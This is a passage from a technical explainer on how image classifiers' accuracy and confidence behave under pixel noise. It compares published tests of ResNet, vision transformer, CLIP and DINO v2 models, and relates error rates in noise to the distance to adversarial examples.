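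The unchanged confidence scores at σ = 5 may be appropriate, because accuracy may also have stayed the same. The experiment used no labels, so it could not measure accuracy. The result for dead pixels is stronger evidence of overconfidence. As the share of pixels set to black or white rose to 60%, NASNetAlarge became less confident, as it should. Beyond 60%, its confidence rose. At 100%, with nothing left of the original picture, it labelled every image "window screen" and was more confident overall than on clean photographs. This shows that confidence can rise under heavy noise, but the networks date from 2018 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often this happens in current models.

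There are few figures from 2026. In the malaria study from the first section, one network's reported confidence at σ = 0.50 was about 26 percentage points above its accuracy. If that confidence is the top-class probability, the network was overconfident.

Ferdous summarises a 2025 test by Borszukovszki and colleagues of three vision-language models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The confidence these models stated in words became less accurate as Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG compression got stronger, and the models remained overconfident throughout. The models' owners don't release token probabilities, so Ferdous tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food. Each model saw the photographs clean and under six kinds of degradation at three severities. Only the low-light condition included noise, and it also darkened the photographs.

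On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and its token probability an AUROC of 0.92. Ferdous concludes that the model has a usable internal signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but accuracy was 0.99 on about 100 photographs, so the comparison depends on a single wrong answer. The reported interval for token probability, 0.86 to 0.97, comes from resampling the same photographs and cannot show how a different error would have ranked. Severe glare is a better test because it produced about 13 errors. The AUROCs under glare, 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability, also favor token probability, but less strongly.

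The result for severe low light is the firmest because the model made about 78 errors there, with an accuracy of only 0.22. ECE rose to 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.61 for token probability. The AUROC of token probability dropped to 0.62, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.75, and SmolVLM's dropped to 0.54. In both models, token probability therefore lost most or all of its ability to separate correct answers from errors under the condition where a warning was most needed.

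### Permanent confidence or a drift towards a guess

According to one of two accounts, a network stays confident, or becomes more so, on inputs unlike its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of this. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually remains in one region. The differences between the logits then grow in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the class with the largest logit approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes' logits have the same slope in that region.

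The theorem assumes that α can grow without limit. Image intensities stay between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to them. A noise sweep can therefore meet the theorem's conditions only if the noisy pixel values are not clipped. Without clipping, a picture with very strong noise is nearly σ times a fixed random pattern, so raising σ has the same effect as raising α, and a ReLU network's confidence must eventually approach 1. A tester who adds unclipped noise after normalisation could produce this rise and wrongly conclude that the network's confidence also rises on noisy photographs. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, whose layers are not piecewise linear.

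Their results on valid images are more moderate. They made these images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing every intensity at random, then smoothing the result and stretching its contrast. A CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on these images and 0.949 on clean test photographs. An MNIST network had a mean confidence of 0.463 on the noise images and 0.991 on clean test images. Confidence was lower on noise for both networks, but it stayed far above the 0.1 that would be appropriate for an image that contains no digit or object.

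*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* supports the other account, a drift towards the average training label, and attributes it to shrinking signals inside the network. In the later layers, the weights respond strongly only to the few patterns that training images produce. The features of an unfamiliar image match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input is. In the trained networks, these constants alone gave an output close to the average label. Measurements on CIFAR-10 images showed the internal signal shrinking as the noise increased.

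The drift has exceptions. Adversarial changes to digits moved the output further from the average label, and so did impulse noise in face photographs given to a network that estimates age. The network gave noisier faces higher ages, and the researchers guess that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Such exceptions are a particular worry for classifiers of rough or speckled things, because random pixels may resemble one of the classes. NASNetAlarge's "window screen" may be another case.

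The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Within the range of valid images, confidence usually falls as noise grows, but it can level off well above chance or start rising again. To see which happens in a given model, the tester can end the noise sweep with a level that replaces every pixel with a random colour. This removes the picture entirely, so with balanced classes accuracy must be at chance, and mean top-class confidence should be about 1/K for K classes. The tester should also count how often the model picks each class at that level. The sweep should then be repeated with a second kind of noise, since the age network followed the drift under blur but not under impulse noise.

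Training on noise can make this check misleading. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to give equal probabilities to all classes on their noise images. Confidence on such images fell from 0.825 to 0.100, while test error remained 8.87%. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, the second network's confidence was 0.761, compared with 0.764 for the ordinary network. If a model was trained on pure noise, its low confidence on pure noise is therefore weak evidence that it will have low confidence on other unfamiliar images.

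### Why recalibration on clean images may fail

Temperature scaling, described in the previous section, divides every logit by a number T fitted on clean held-out images. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

The same T is used at every noise level, but the value that matches confidence to accuracy changes with the noise. Suppose a two-class model's logits differ by 4 on every clean image, and it classifies 90% of those images correctly. Its confidence is 0.98, and T = 1.82 lowers it to 0.90, matching the accuracy. If noise reduces the logit difference to 3 and accuracy to 60%, confidence is 0.95 without scaling, which is 35 points too high. With T = 1.82 it is 0.84, still 24 points too high, so the T fitted on clean images removes only about a third of the error. The noisy images need T = 7.4, which would reduce confidence on clean images to 0.63.

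Ovadia and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They fitted T on clean images, then measured ECE on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over these versions.

| Test set and method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no recalibration | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
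| CIFAR-10, ten networks averaged | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, no recalibration | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ten networks averaged | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error throughout the table, but by a smaller proportion at the upper quartile, where calibration was worst. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks reduced it more, probably in part because the networks tend to disagree on damaged images, which lowers the average probability of the top class. Averaging five networks gave most of the benefit. The figures pool noise with blur, fog and other corruptions, so they are a guide to the size of the effect rather than a prediction for pixel noise.

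Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Ferdous fitted a temperature of T = 0.50 on clean photographs, where ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002, but in severe low light ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant signal cannot add information to it, which is true but doesn't explain why the error grew. A simpler explanation fits the numbers if the temperature was applied to the stated percentages. Qwen2-VL-2B was underconfident on clean photographs, stating about 0.90 when it was right on 99%, so the fit raised its confidence. The same temperature raises the 0.87 it stated in low light to 0.98, which is 0.76 above its accuracy of 0.22.

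The fitted value of T is therefore worth reporting. If T is above 1, scaling will usually reduce overconfidence under noise, though not enough to remove it. If T is below 1, the model was underconfident on clean images, and scaling will add to any overconfidence that noise causes.

A developer can also try to improve calibration during training. In *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, Liu (2026) multiplies a network's internal features by smoothly varying random factors while it trains. Liu reports a lower ECE on clean ImageNet photographs and on seven selected ImageNet-C corruptions, with competitive accuracy. A tester would still have to run a noise sweep on such a model, because a result pooled over seven corruptions doesn't show how the model performs under any one of them.

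### What the curves mean for a system that defers

A system that defers images to a person accepts the model's answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. At each noise level, the tester should record both the share of images deferred and the accuracy on those accepted, because the accepted answers may be unreliable even if the system defers more images as the noise grows.

Ahmed and colleagues show that these numbers can diverge widely. They trained a second kind of network that outputs a variance with each answer, and deferred images whose variance was above a fixed threshold. On the tissue slides, the strictest threshold deferred 50% of clean images and 86% of images with high noise, and accuracy on the accepted images fell only from 96.8% to 93.2%. On the CT scans, the loosest threshold deferred 22% of clean images and 59% of noisy ones, but accuracy on the accepted images fell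 from 98.1% to 60.5%. For every 1,000 scans received, the number of wrong answers accepted rose from 15 to 164. Even the strictest threshold, which deferred 90% of the noisy scans, left an accuracy of only 79.7% on the rest. Results in a clinic could be worse, because the researchers chose the thresholds based on how the variance changed on the test images.

The first column of the table below describes how the curves change as noise rises, and the AUROC values are for the noisy levels.

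| Pattern | What it means | Consequence for deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and confidence both stay level | The noise has little effect on the model | The clean threshold still works, within the noise levels tested |
| Both fall together, AUROC stays high | Confidence reflects the damage, both on average and image by image | Accepted answers stay fairly reliable, but people have to handle many more cases |
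| Both fall together, AUROC near 0.5 | Confidence is right on average but can't identify the wrong answers | Deferring some images doesn't make the rest more accurate, so the system should defer all images at that noise level |
| Accuracy falls, confidence stays high, AUROC stays high | The confidences are too high but still in a useful order | The clean threshold accepts too many errors, and a higher one chosen on noisy images can help |
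| Accuracy falls, confidence stays high, AUROC near 0.5 | Confidence gives no warning | No threshold works, and the system needs a separate check of image quality before the classifier |
| Confidence falls, accuracy stays level | The model is becoming underconfident | Few extra errors get through, but people review many answers that were right |
| Confidence falls, then rises again under strong noise | The model may be mistaking noise for one of its classes | Deferral can work under moderate noise and fail under heavy noise, so the system needs an upper limit on noise |

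## Comparing models: what published tests have found

The most useful published results come from papers that tested several models on the same pictures with the same noise. Swingler's 2022 test is a good example to follow because it measured rank and true-class probability as well as accuracy.

### Swingler's three networks

Swingler used ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and InceptionV3 with the standard ImageNet weights from the Keras library, and set the step sizes by trial so that accuracy would be close to zero by the last of the 30 levels. The correct label's rank is 0 when the network puts it first, and would average about 500 among ImageNet's 1,000 classes if the network guessed at random. Rank shows how badly a wrong answer missed, whereas accuracy is the same whether the correct label came second or hundredth.

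The table shows how much of each change brought accuracy down to 50%.

| Change to the picture | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new colours | 8% of pixels | 16% of pixels | 24% of pixels |
| Random pixels exchanged | 9% of pixels | 13% of pixels | 22% of pixels |
| Small black boxes | 90 boxes | 224 boxes | 176 boxes |
| Repeated 5 × 5 blur | 4 times | 2 times | 5 times |

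The order for random colours is clear even with 590 photographs and an interval of ±4 points. InceptionV3 lost 50 points in twelve steps of 2%, or about 4 points per step, so sampling error could move its result by about one step. ResNet50 fell faster, so its result could move by only about a third of a step. The networks are four steps apart. The order changes with other kinds of damage, and EfficientNetB0 withstood the most black boxes but the least blur.

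The curves for rank and probability are averages over many kinds of degradation, and they may leave out random noise. The paper describes 15 kinds but averages over 14, and random noise is missing from the legend of its plots. The 50% levels are the only figures for noise alone.

The comparison is also limited because it used training images that ResNet50 classified correctly. This guarantees a starting accuracy of 100% only for ResNet50, although the paper's tables give 100% for all three networks. The networks date from 2015 to 2019, and Swingler presents them as illustrations, not as a ranking.

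Image size may also explain part of InceptionV3's lead. Its default input in Keras is 299 × 299 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 for the other two. If Swingler used these defaults, an InceptionV3 image that had lost 24% of its pixels still had about 68,000 original ones, more than the roughly 50,000 in a noise-free image for the other networks.

### Results since 2022

Newer tests often include vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another. Older convolutional networks such as ResNet build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

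Athreya and Rosen compared ResNet-50 with the transformer ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, while ViT-B/16's fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. They used 200 images, so the margins of error are about ±7 points for the 63.0% and ±4 points for the 91.5%, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The transformer also stayed above 89% under shot noise, uniform noise and speckle (noise proportional to brightness), but it scored 62.0% under salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise is a different kind of noise from Gaussian, and at mid-grey it was also stronger.

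ResNet-50's accuracy was exactly 10.0% under both salt-and-pepper and shot noise. The 200 images included 20 from each of ten classes, so a network that gives every image the same label scores exactly 10.0%. Random guessing would get exactly 20 images right only about 9% of the time. ResNet-50 therefore probably gave every image the same label, which counting how often it predicted each class would confirm.

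Accuracy at a given σ also depends on the rest of the test set-up. Athreya and Rosen also ran the transformer on CIFAR-10-C, where it scored 68.3% at severity 5. That is 23 points lower than in their own test, although σ is 0.10 in both. Even at severity 1, where σ is 0.04, it scored only 88.7%.

A likely reason is that CIFAR-10-C adds its noise before the image is enlarged for the transformer. If Athreya and Rosen added theirs afterwards, each original pixel had already become roughly 49 pixels, each of which received independent noise. Averaging over those pixels reduces the noise from σ = 0.1 to about 0.014.

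In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models trained on very large collections of pictures. Such a model turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for classification. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures, and Meta trained DINO v2 on 142 million unlabeled ones. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy fell by 2.4 points and DINO v2's by 0.9 points, averaged over five levels of Gaussian noise from σ = 0.02 to σ = 0.10.

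These small losses are evidence of robustness only to mild noise, since even the strongest level lies between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The results are for models that were already several years old when the paper appeared (CLIP dates from 2021 and DINO v2 from 2023).

Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, looked at size within one family. They tested eight versions of EfficientNet, from B0 with 5.3 million trained weights to B7 with 66 million. Their noise follows a schedule used in training image generators, which fades the picture as it adds noise:

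$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

x_0 is a pixel's intensity before noise is added, and ᾱ_t falls from about 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises to 5,000. Larger networks were more accurate and their accuracy fell more sharply, but all eight networks had a critical point near step 1,846, which Seidler and Abel compare to a phase transition in physics.

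The pictures, rather than the networks, may explain the shared point, because very little is left to recognise at that step. The noise schedule makes √ᾱ about 0.03 there, so only about 3% of the picture's contrast remains, under noise with a standard deviation of almost 1. If the intensities ran from 0 to 1, this equals adding noise of σ = 33 to the original picture. If they ran from 0 to 255, the equivalent σ is only 0.13 on the 0 to 1 scale, but the network still has little to recognise because the picture it receives is almost black.

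The larger networks' sharper fall is also partly due to their higher starting accuracy. When all the curves end at the same level, those that start higher have to fall further over the same range. The paper reports the accuracies only in plots and names two different test sets for them: the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images and Imagenette, a ten-class subset. This makes the results hard to compare with others.

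High accuracy on clean medical images can easily be mistaken for evidence of robustness. Reddy, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-class classification of brain tumor using a ResNet101 backbone*, report 99.21% accuracy on 508 brain scans, or four errors. They added Gaussian noise to the training images but only resized and normalised the test images, so the 99.21% is the accuracy without added noise, where a noise curve would start. The malaria study from the first section added noise to its test images. At σ = 0.50, its vision transformer was only 7 percentage points above guessing, assuming infected and uninfected cells are equally common.

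### Which results can be compared

The table collects the accuracies from tests that give both a starting value and a value under noise.

| Test | Model | Pictures | Noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swingler | ResNet50 | ImageNet, 590 training images | 8% of pixels replaced | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Swingler | EfficientNetB0 | Same 590 images | 16% of pixels replaced | 100% | 50% | 50 |
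| Swingler | InceptionV3 | Same 590 images | 24% of pixels replaced | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Athreya and Rosen | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, 200 images | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 89.5% | 63.0% | 26.5 |
| Athreya and Rosen | ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, 200 images | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 96.0% | 91.5% | 4.5 |
| Athreya and Rosen | ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10-C, three samples | Gaussian, σ = 0.10, severity 5 | 95.8% | 68.3% | 27.5 |
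| Liu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | Gaussian, average over σ = 0.02 to 0.10 | 68.4% | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | DINO v2 ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | Same | 86.6% | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Food101 | Same | 92.0% | 86.6% | 5.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | DINO v2 ViT-g/14 | Food101 | Same | 94.1% | 89.7% | 4.4 |

Swingler's three rows can be compared with each other, using the share of pixels replaced as the result. ResNet-50 can also be compared with ViT-B/16 at σ = 0.1, and CLIP with DINO v2 on the same pictures. Other comparisons mix differences between the models with differences between the tests.

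The choice of pictures can matter more than the choice of model. Under the same noise, CLIP lost 2.4 points on ImageNet and 5.4 on Food101, a collection of food photographs, while DINO v2 lost 0.9 and 4.4. The two models' losses differed by at most 1.5 points on either set.

DINO v2's smaller losses compared with CLIP's could come from its classifier's final layer, which was trained on labelled pictures, as well as from the model beneath it. CLIP chose the class whose written name had the embedding closest to the picture's, without training on labelled pictures.

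### Reducing a curve to one number

Papers often reduce a noise curve to a single score, and the choice of score can determine which model ranks first. A(σ) is accuracy at noise level σ, so A(0) is accuracy on clean images.

- The absolute drop is A(0) − A(σ), in percentage points.
- The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by A(0).
- The level at half accuracy is the σ at which accuracy reaches 50%, or the σ at which it reaches half of A(0). Papers use the name for both.
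- The area under the curve, divided by the range of σ, is the average accuracy over that range:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} A(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

Here are invented curves for two models:

| Model | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Y | 60% | 48% | 38% | 32% | 28% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives these scores:

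| Score | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop at σ = 0.2 | 30 points | 22 points | Y |
| Relative drop at σ = 0.2 | 33% | 37% | X |
| σ at which accuracy is 50% | 0.23 | 0.08 | X |
| σ at which accuracy is half its clean value | 0.25 | 0.35 | Y |
| Average accuracy from σ = 0 to 0.4 | 55.0% | 40.5% | X |
| Average accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.61 | 0.68 | Y |

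X wins on three scores and Y wins on the other three, and all six are calculated correctly. Scores that compare a model with its own clean accuracy tend to favour Y because its clean accuracy is lower. Someone choosing a model for a camera with a known noise level needs only the accuracy at that level. X is more accurate at σ = 0.2 (60% to 38%), while Y is more accurate at σ = 0.4 (28% to 10%).

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) measure relative robustness as A(σ)/A(0), which is 1 minus the relative drop. This ratio rises roughly in line with accuracy in their results, although they describe it as independent of absolute performance and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets.

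Relative robustness also treats zero as the lowest possible score, when a classifier that has lost the picture entirely still scores at chance. ResNet-50's 10.0% under salt-and-pepper noise counts as keeping 11% of its accuracy, although with ten balanced classes it has kept nothing. With K balanced classes, subtracting chance from both scores fixes this:

$$\frac{A(\sigma) - 1/K}{A(0) - 1/K}$$

The area under the accuracy curve depends on where the sweep stops and how its levels are spaced. Between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, average accuracy is 20% for X and 30% for Y, although X has the higher average over the whole range. A plain average over the five ImageNet-C severities gives extra weight to mild noise, because the lower levels are closer together. Plotting the same results against variance instead of σ would also change the area.

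In an older proposal, *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) combined mean accuracy with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. They calculated both over 69 versions of a CIFAR-10 test set, each with 500 images, including versions with both noise and rotation. In their scheme, a model is better if its mean accuracy is higher and its coefficient of variation is lower.

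For the five points of each invented curve, X has a mean of 54% and a variation of 56%, and Y has a mean of 41% and a variation of 28%. Neither model is better on both measures, so reporting both is more accurate than naming a single winner. The variation should never be reported without the mean, because a classifier that scores 10% at every noise level has a variation of zero.

All these scores work for mean true-class probability too, once the tester has corrected for differences in logit scale.

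### Training data and model size

The published evidence on training data and model size is mixed. Pathak and colleagues tested programs that locate objects described in words, mainly under pixelation, air turbulence and motion blur. Relative robustness had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.78 with model size, but only 0.22 to 0.42 with the amount of pre-training data. These results are indirect evidence about classifiers under pixel noise, although the pattern was similar with salt-and-pepper noise.

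Much of the correlation between size and robustness may come from architecture, because the larger models were mostly transformers. A transformer with 303 million weights was about as robust as one with 195 million.

The content of the extra data may matter more than the amount. RegionCLIP, a convolutional model, kept 35% of its score under pixelation, and 55% after further training on clean photographs from the same collection as the test images. The same kind of training raised the figure for the transformer FIBER-B only from 62% to 63%.

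Liu and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones when a picture was altered, while the larger DINO v2 model was more stable than the smaller one. They measured stability by finding the smallest ball that encloses the embeddings of all the altered versions of a picture. Every embedding has length 1, so the ball's radius lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller radius means a more stable output.

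The radius needs no labels, and it tracked accuracy well within a model. Its correlation with the fall in accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94 across nine kinds of change. It is less reliable for comparing models, because the same movement may cross a class boundary in one model and stay far from any boundary in another. A useless model can also have a tiny radius. Training CLIP only to keep its embeddings stable reduced the radius to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%.

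### Architecture

Liu and colleagues compared CLIP transformers and ResNets trained by the same method on the same data, which makes this the fairest comparison of architectures in these papers. The transformers had a smaller radius under all nine kinds of change and on all three sets of pictures. Size doesn't explain the result, since one of the transformers had 304 million weights and the ResNet compared with it had 420 million.

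The object detectors gave similar results. Among the GLEE detectors, the version with a ResNet kept 52% of its score under pixelation, and two versions with transformers kept 69% and 85%. Pathak and colleagues also found that detectors with similar image networks had similar robustness, even when the rest of their design differed.

The CIFAR-10 result points the same way but is weaker evidence on this question. ViT-B/16 had more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, and Athreya and Rosen trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15,000 for ResNet-50. Architecture may therefore account for only part of the 28.5-point gap under noise.

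### Reliance on fine detail

Independent pixel noise is equally strong at every scale of detail, but most of the contrast in an ordinary photograph lies in broad shapes and shading, so noise hides fine texture first. At σ = 0.1, a texture with a contrast of 0.1 between neighbouring pixels is no stronger than the noise. An object that differs from its background by 0.1 over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels is easy to detect, because averaging over each block reduces σ to 0.0125. A network that relies on texture should therefore lose accuracy sooner than one that relies on shape.

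Blur also removes fine detail, so a network that relies on fine detail should do badly under blur too. Two comparisons don't fit this prediction. In Swingler's test, ResNet50 withstood half as much noise as EfficientNetB0 but twice as many rounds of blur. Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO v2 transformers of the same size. DINO v2 was more stable under Gaussian noise but less stable under defocus blur, where its radius on ImageNet was 0.146 and CLIP's was 0.108. Reliance on fine detail may contribute to the differences between models, but it cannot be the whole cause.

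A tester can examine it more directly by limiting the noise to one scale at a time:

1. Draw Gaussian noise for the whole picture and apply a Fourier transform, which separates it into coarse and fine patterns.
2. Keep one band of patterns, set the rest to zero and transform back.
3. Rescale the result to a fixed RMS change, small enough that clipping has little effect.
4. Repeat for each band and compare the accuracies.

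A model that fails mainly in the fine bands relies on detail that ordinary pixel noise destroys early. If a model fails mainly in the coarse bands, its weakness under ordinary noise needs another explanation.

### Stored normalisation statistics

In evaluation mode, batch normalisation relies on the mean and variance stored during training. Leaving out the learned scale and shift that follow, a signal h becomes

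$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{train}}}}$$

The stored mean and variance may no longer fit when the images are noisy. Suppose a signal had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training, and noise raises the variance to 4. After rescaling, its standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. If the signal is normally distributed and passes through a ReLU, its average output rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The next layer's stored mean is based on the lower value, so the mismatch can grow from layer to layer.

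This could explain part of the gap between ResNets and transformers, because ResNets normally use batch normalisation, while the transformers in the table calculate their normalisation from the current picture. It is a less obvious explanation for the differences between Swingler's three networks, which all use batch normalisation, though the size of the mismatch could vary between them.

The comparisons in the table don't separate this effect from the others, but a tester can do so by running the noisy pictures through the network twice. The first run uses the original network. Before the second, the tester recalculates the stored means and variances from a separate, unlabelled set of pictures with the same noise and a normal mix of classes, keeping the learned weights fixed. Any accuracy that returns in the second run was lost to outdated statistics, not to missing information in the pictures.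 The results should list the recalculated network as a separate model, because a system in use could make the same correction only if it had enough pictures at a steady noise level.

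## What random noise reveals about worst-case changes

The share of noisy copies that a model misclassifies gives an estimate of the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error, which is the smallest change an attacker needs. In this section, n is the number of intensities in a picture and d is a distance.

### The distance to a noisy copy and to the nearest error

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their intensities. This equals the RMS change times √n, where n is the number of intensities, so before clipping, a copy with Gaussian noise is about σ√n from the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 intensities, so at σ = 0.1 almost every noisy copy is between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original.

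In any single direction, however, the noise is short. The part of it that points along one fixed direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, however many intensities the picture has. Now suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the clean picture. A noisy copy is wrong if the part of its noise that points straight at the boundary is longer than d. The failure rate f is therefore

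$$f = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(f)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ⁻¹(f) is negative when f is below one half. This is the earlier linear approximation of the margin, expressed as a distance.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that fails on 1% of noisy pictures at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean picture, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away. If a picture had only three intensities, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The table applies the formula to other failure rates at σ = 0.1.

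| Failure rate | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noisy CIFAR-10 copy is farther by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

Reducing the failure rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, and both distances are tiny. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each intensity by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which nobody would notice.

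### How well the formula fits trained networks

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. They searched for the actual nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping the total change within a limit.

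Most results were close to the prediction. Each plotted point was a median over 50 pictures, so the agreement supports the formula for a test set more than for any one picture. The PGD search also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, because it may have missed a closer one.

The formula's prediction can be well off for a single picture. With σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.25, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.19. A search for any error found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would have been labelled "indri", so either such errors were common or the boundary was strongly curved. A tester who applies the formula should count errors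 of every kind, because the rate of the rarest kind is a poor guide to the distance of the closest error.

The CIFAR-10 network that fit the formula worst had been trained adversarially, meaning on images that a search had altered to cause errors. Its nearest errors were farther away than its noise results predicted. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more than training on Gaussian noise did, but it had a smaller effect on the σ that a network could withstand. A noise curve is therefore a poor way to judge whether a noise-trained network or an adversarially trained one is safer from attack.

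One adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small worst-case changes better than an ordinary network but did worse under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, scoring 78.2% compared with 96.9%. Earlier work had found that the adversarially trained network learned to threshold its input, turning greys into black or white. Thresholding removes small changes completely but doesn't help against large ones.

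A more recent result supports the link between Gaussian noise and attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes networks with random noise added to their internal signals, patterned on the signals' responses to altered pictures. Patterns from pictures with Gaussian noise protected against most attacks about as well as patterns from the attacks themselves. Patterns from other everyday changes to the pictures gave only some protection.

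### A bound that needs no flat boundary

For noisy copies, a version of the formula holds for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share f < 1/2 of the noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(f). For example, if 1% are errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within 0.23. The bound holds because, among all error regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary is farthest from the other copies.

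This bound doesn't apply to the clean picture. If a classifier failed only on the 1% of noisy copies farthest from it, then for a CIFAR-10 picture at σ = 0.1, the nearest error would be about 5.7 from the clean picture but only about 0.16 from a typical noisy copy. The PGD results show that real networks don't behave like this, which only experiments can establish.

Ford and colleagues found that all five models they compared with the bound were already close to it. They concluded that adversarial training had made models more robust to small changes to noisy pictures mainly by reducing their errors in noise. Saving noisy pictures as JPEG files can also greatly reduce accuracy, even though the change is hard to see. A noise-trained ImageNet network was 57% accurate at the strongest ImageNet-C level of Gaussian noise when the program added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published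 JPEG files.

### Using noise to check a defence

Many proposed defences against attack have failed because they only blocked the search for errors and left the errors in place. For example, rounding every intensity to a few levels erases most tiny changes, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A search that works around the rounding still finds the errors.

Testing with random noise doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't improve its result by hiding them. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet, including rounding, JPEG compression and random resizing, on images with Gaussian noise. None improved accuracy, and other researchers had already shown that none gave real protection. The check takes little compute, and Ford and colleagues argue that it would have exposed these defences earlier. The MNIST network would also have failed it despite being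 harder to attack with small changes, so a failed check is a reason to try stronger searches rather than proof that a defence is useless.

### The ratio of random to worst-case changes

Dividing the length of the noise by the distance to a flat boundary gives

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{n}}{d} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{-\Phi^{-1}(f)}$$

At a failure rate of 16%, the denominator is 1, so the ratio is √n, as in the first section. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 388. At a failure rate of 1%, the ratio for the same picture size is 167.

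*Robustness of classifiers*, by Fawzi and colleagues, extends the √n ratio to curved boundaries. It measures curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary without crossing it. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat, but it must be smaller the more sharply the boundary bends. For a completely random direction, the proof requires the ball's radius to be at least 5n times the distance to the nearest error, which is more than 750,000 times for a 224 × 224 colour picture.

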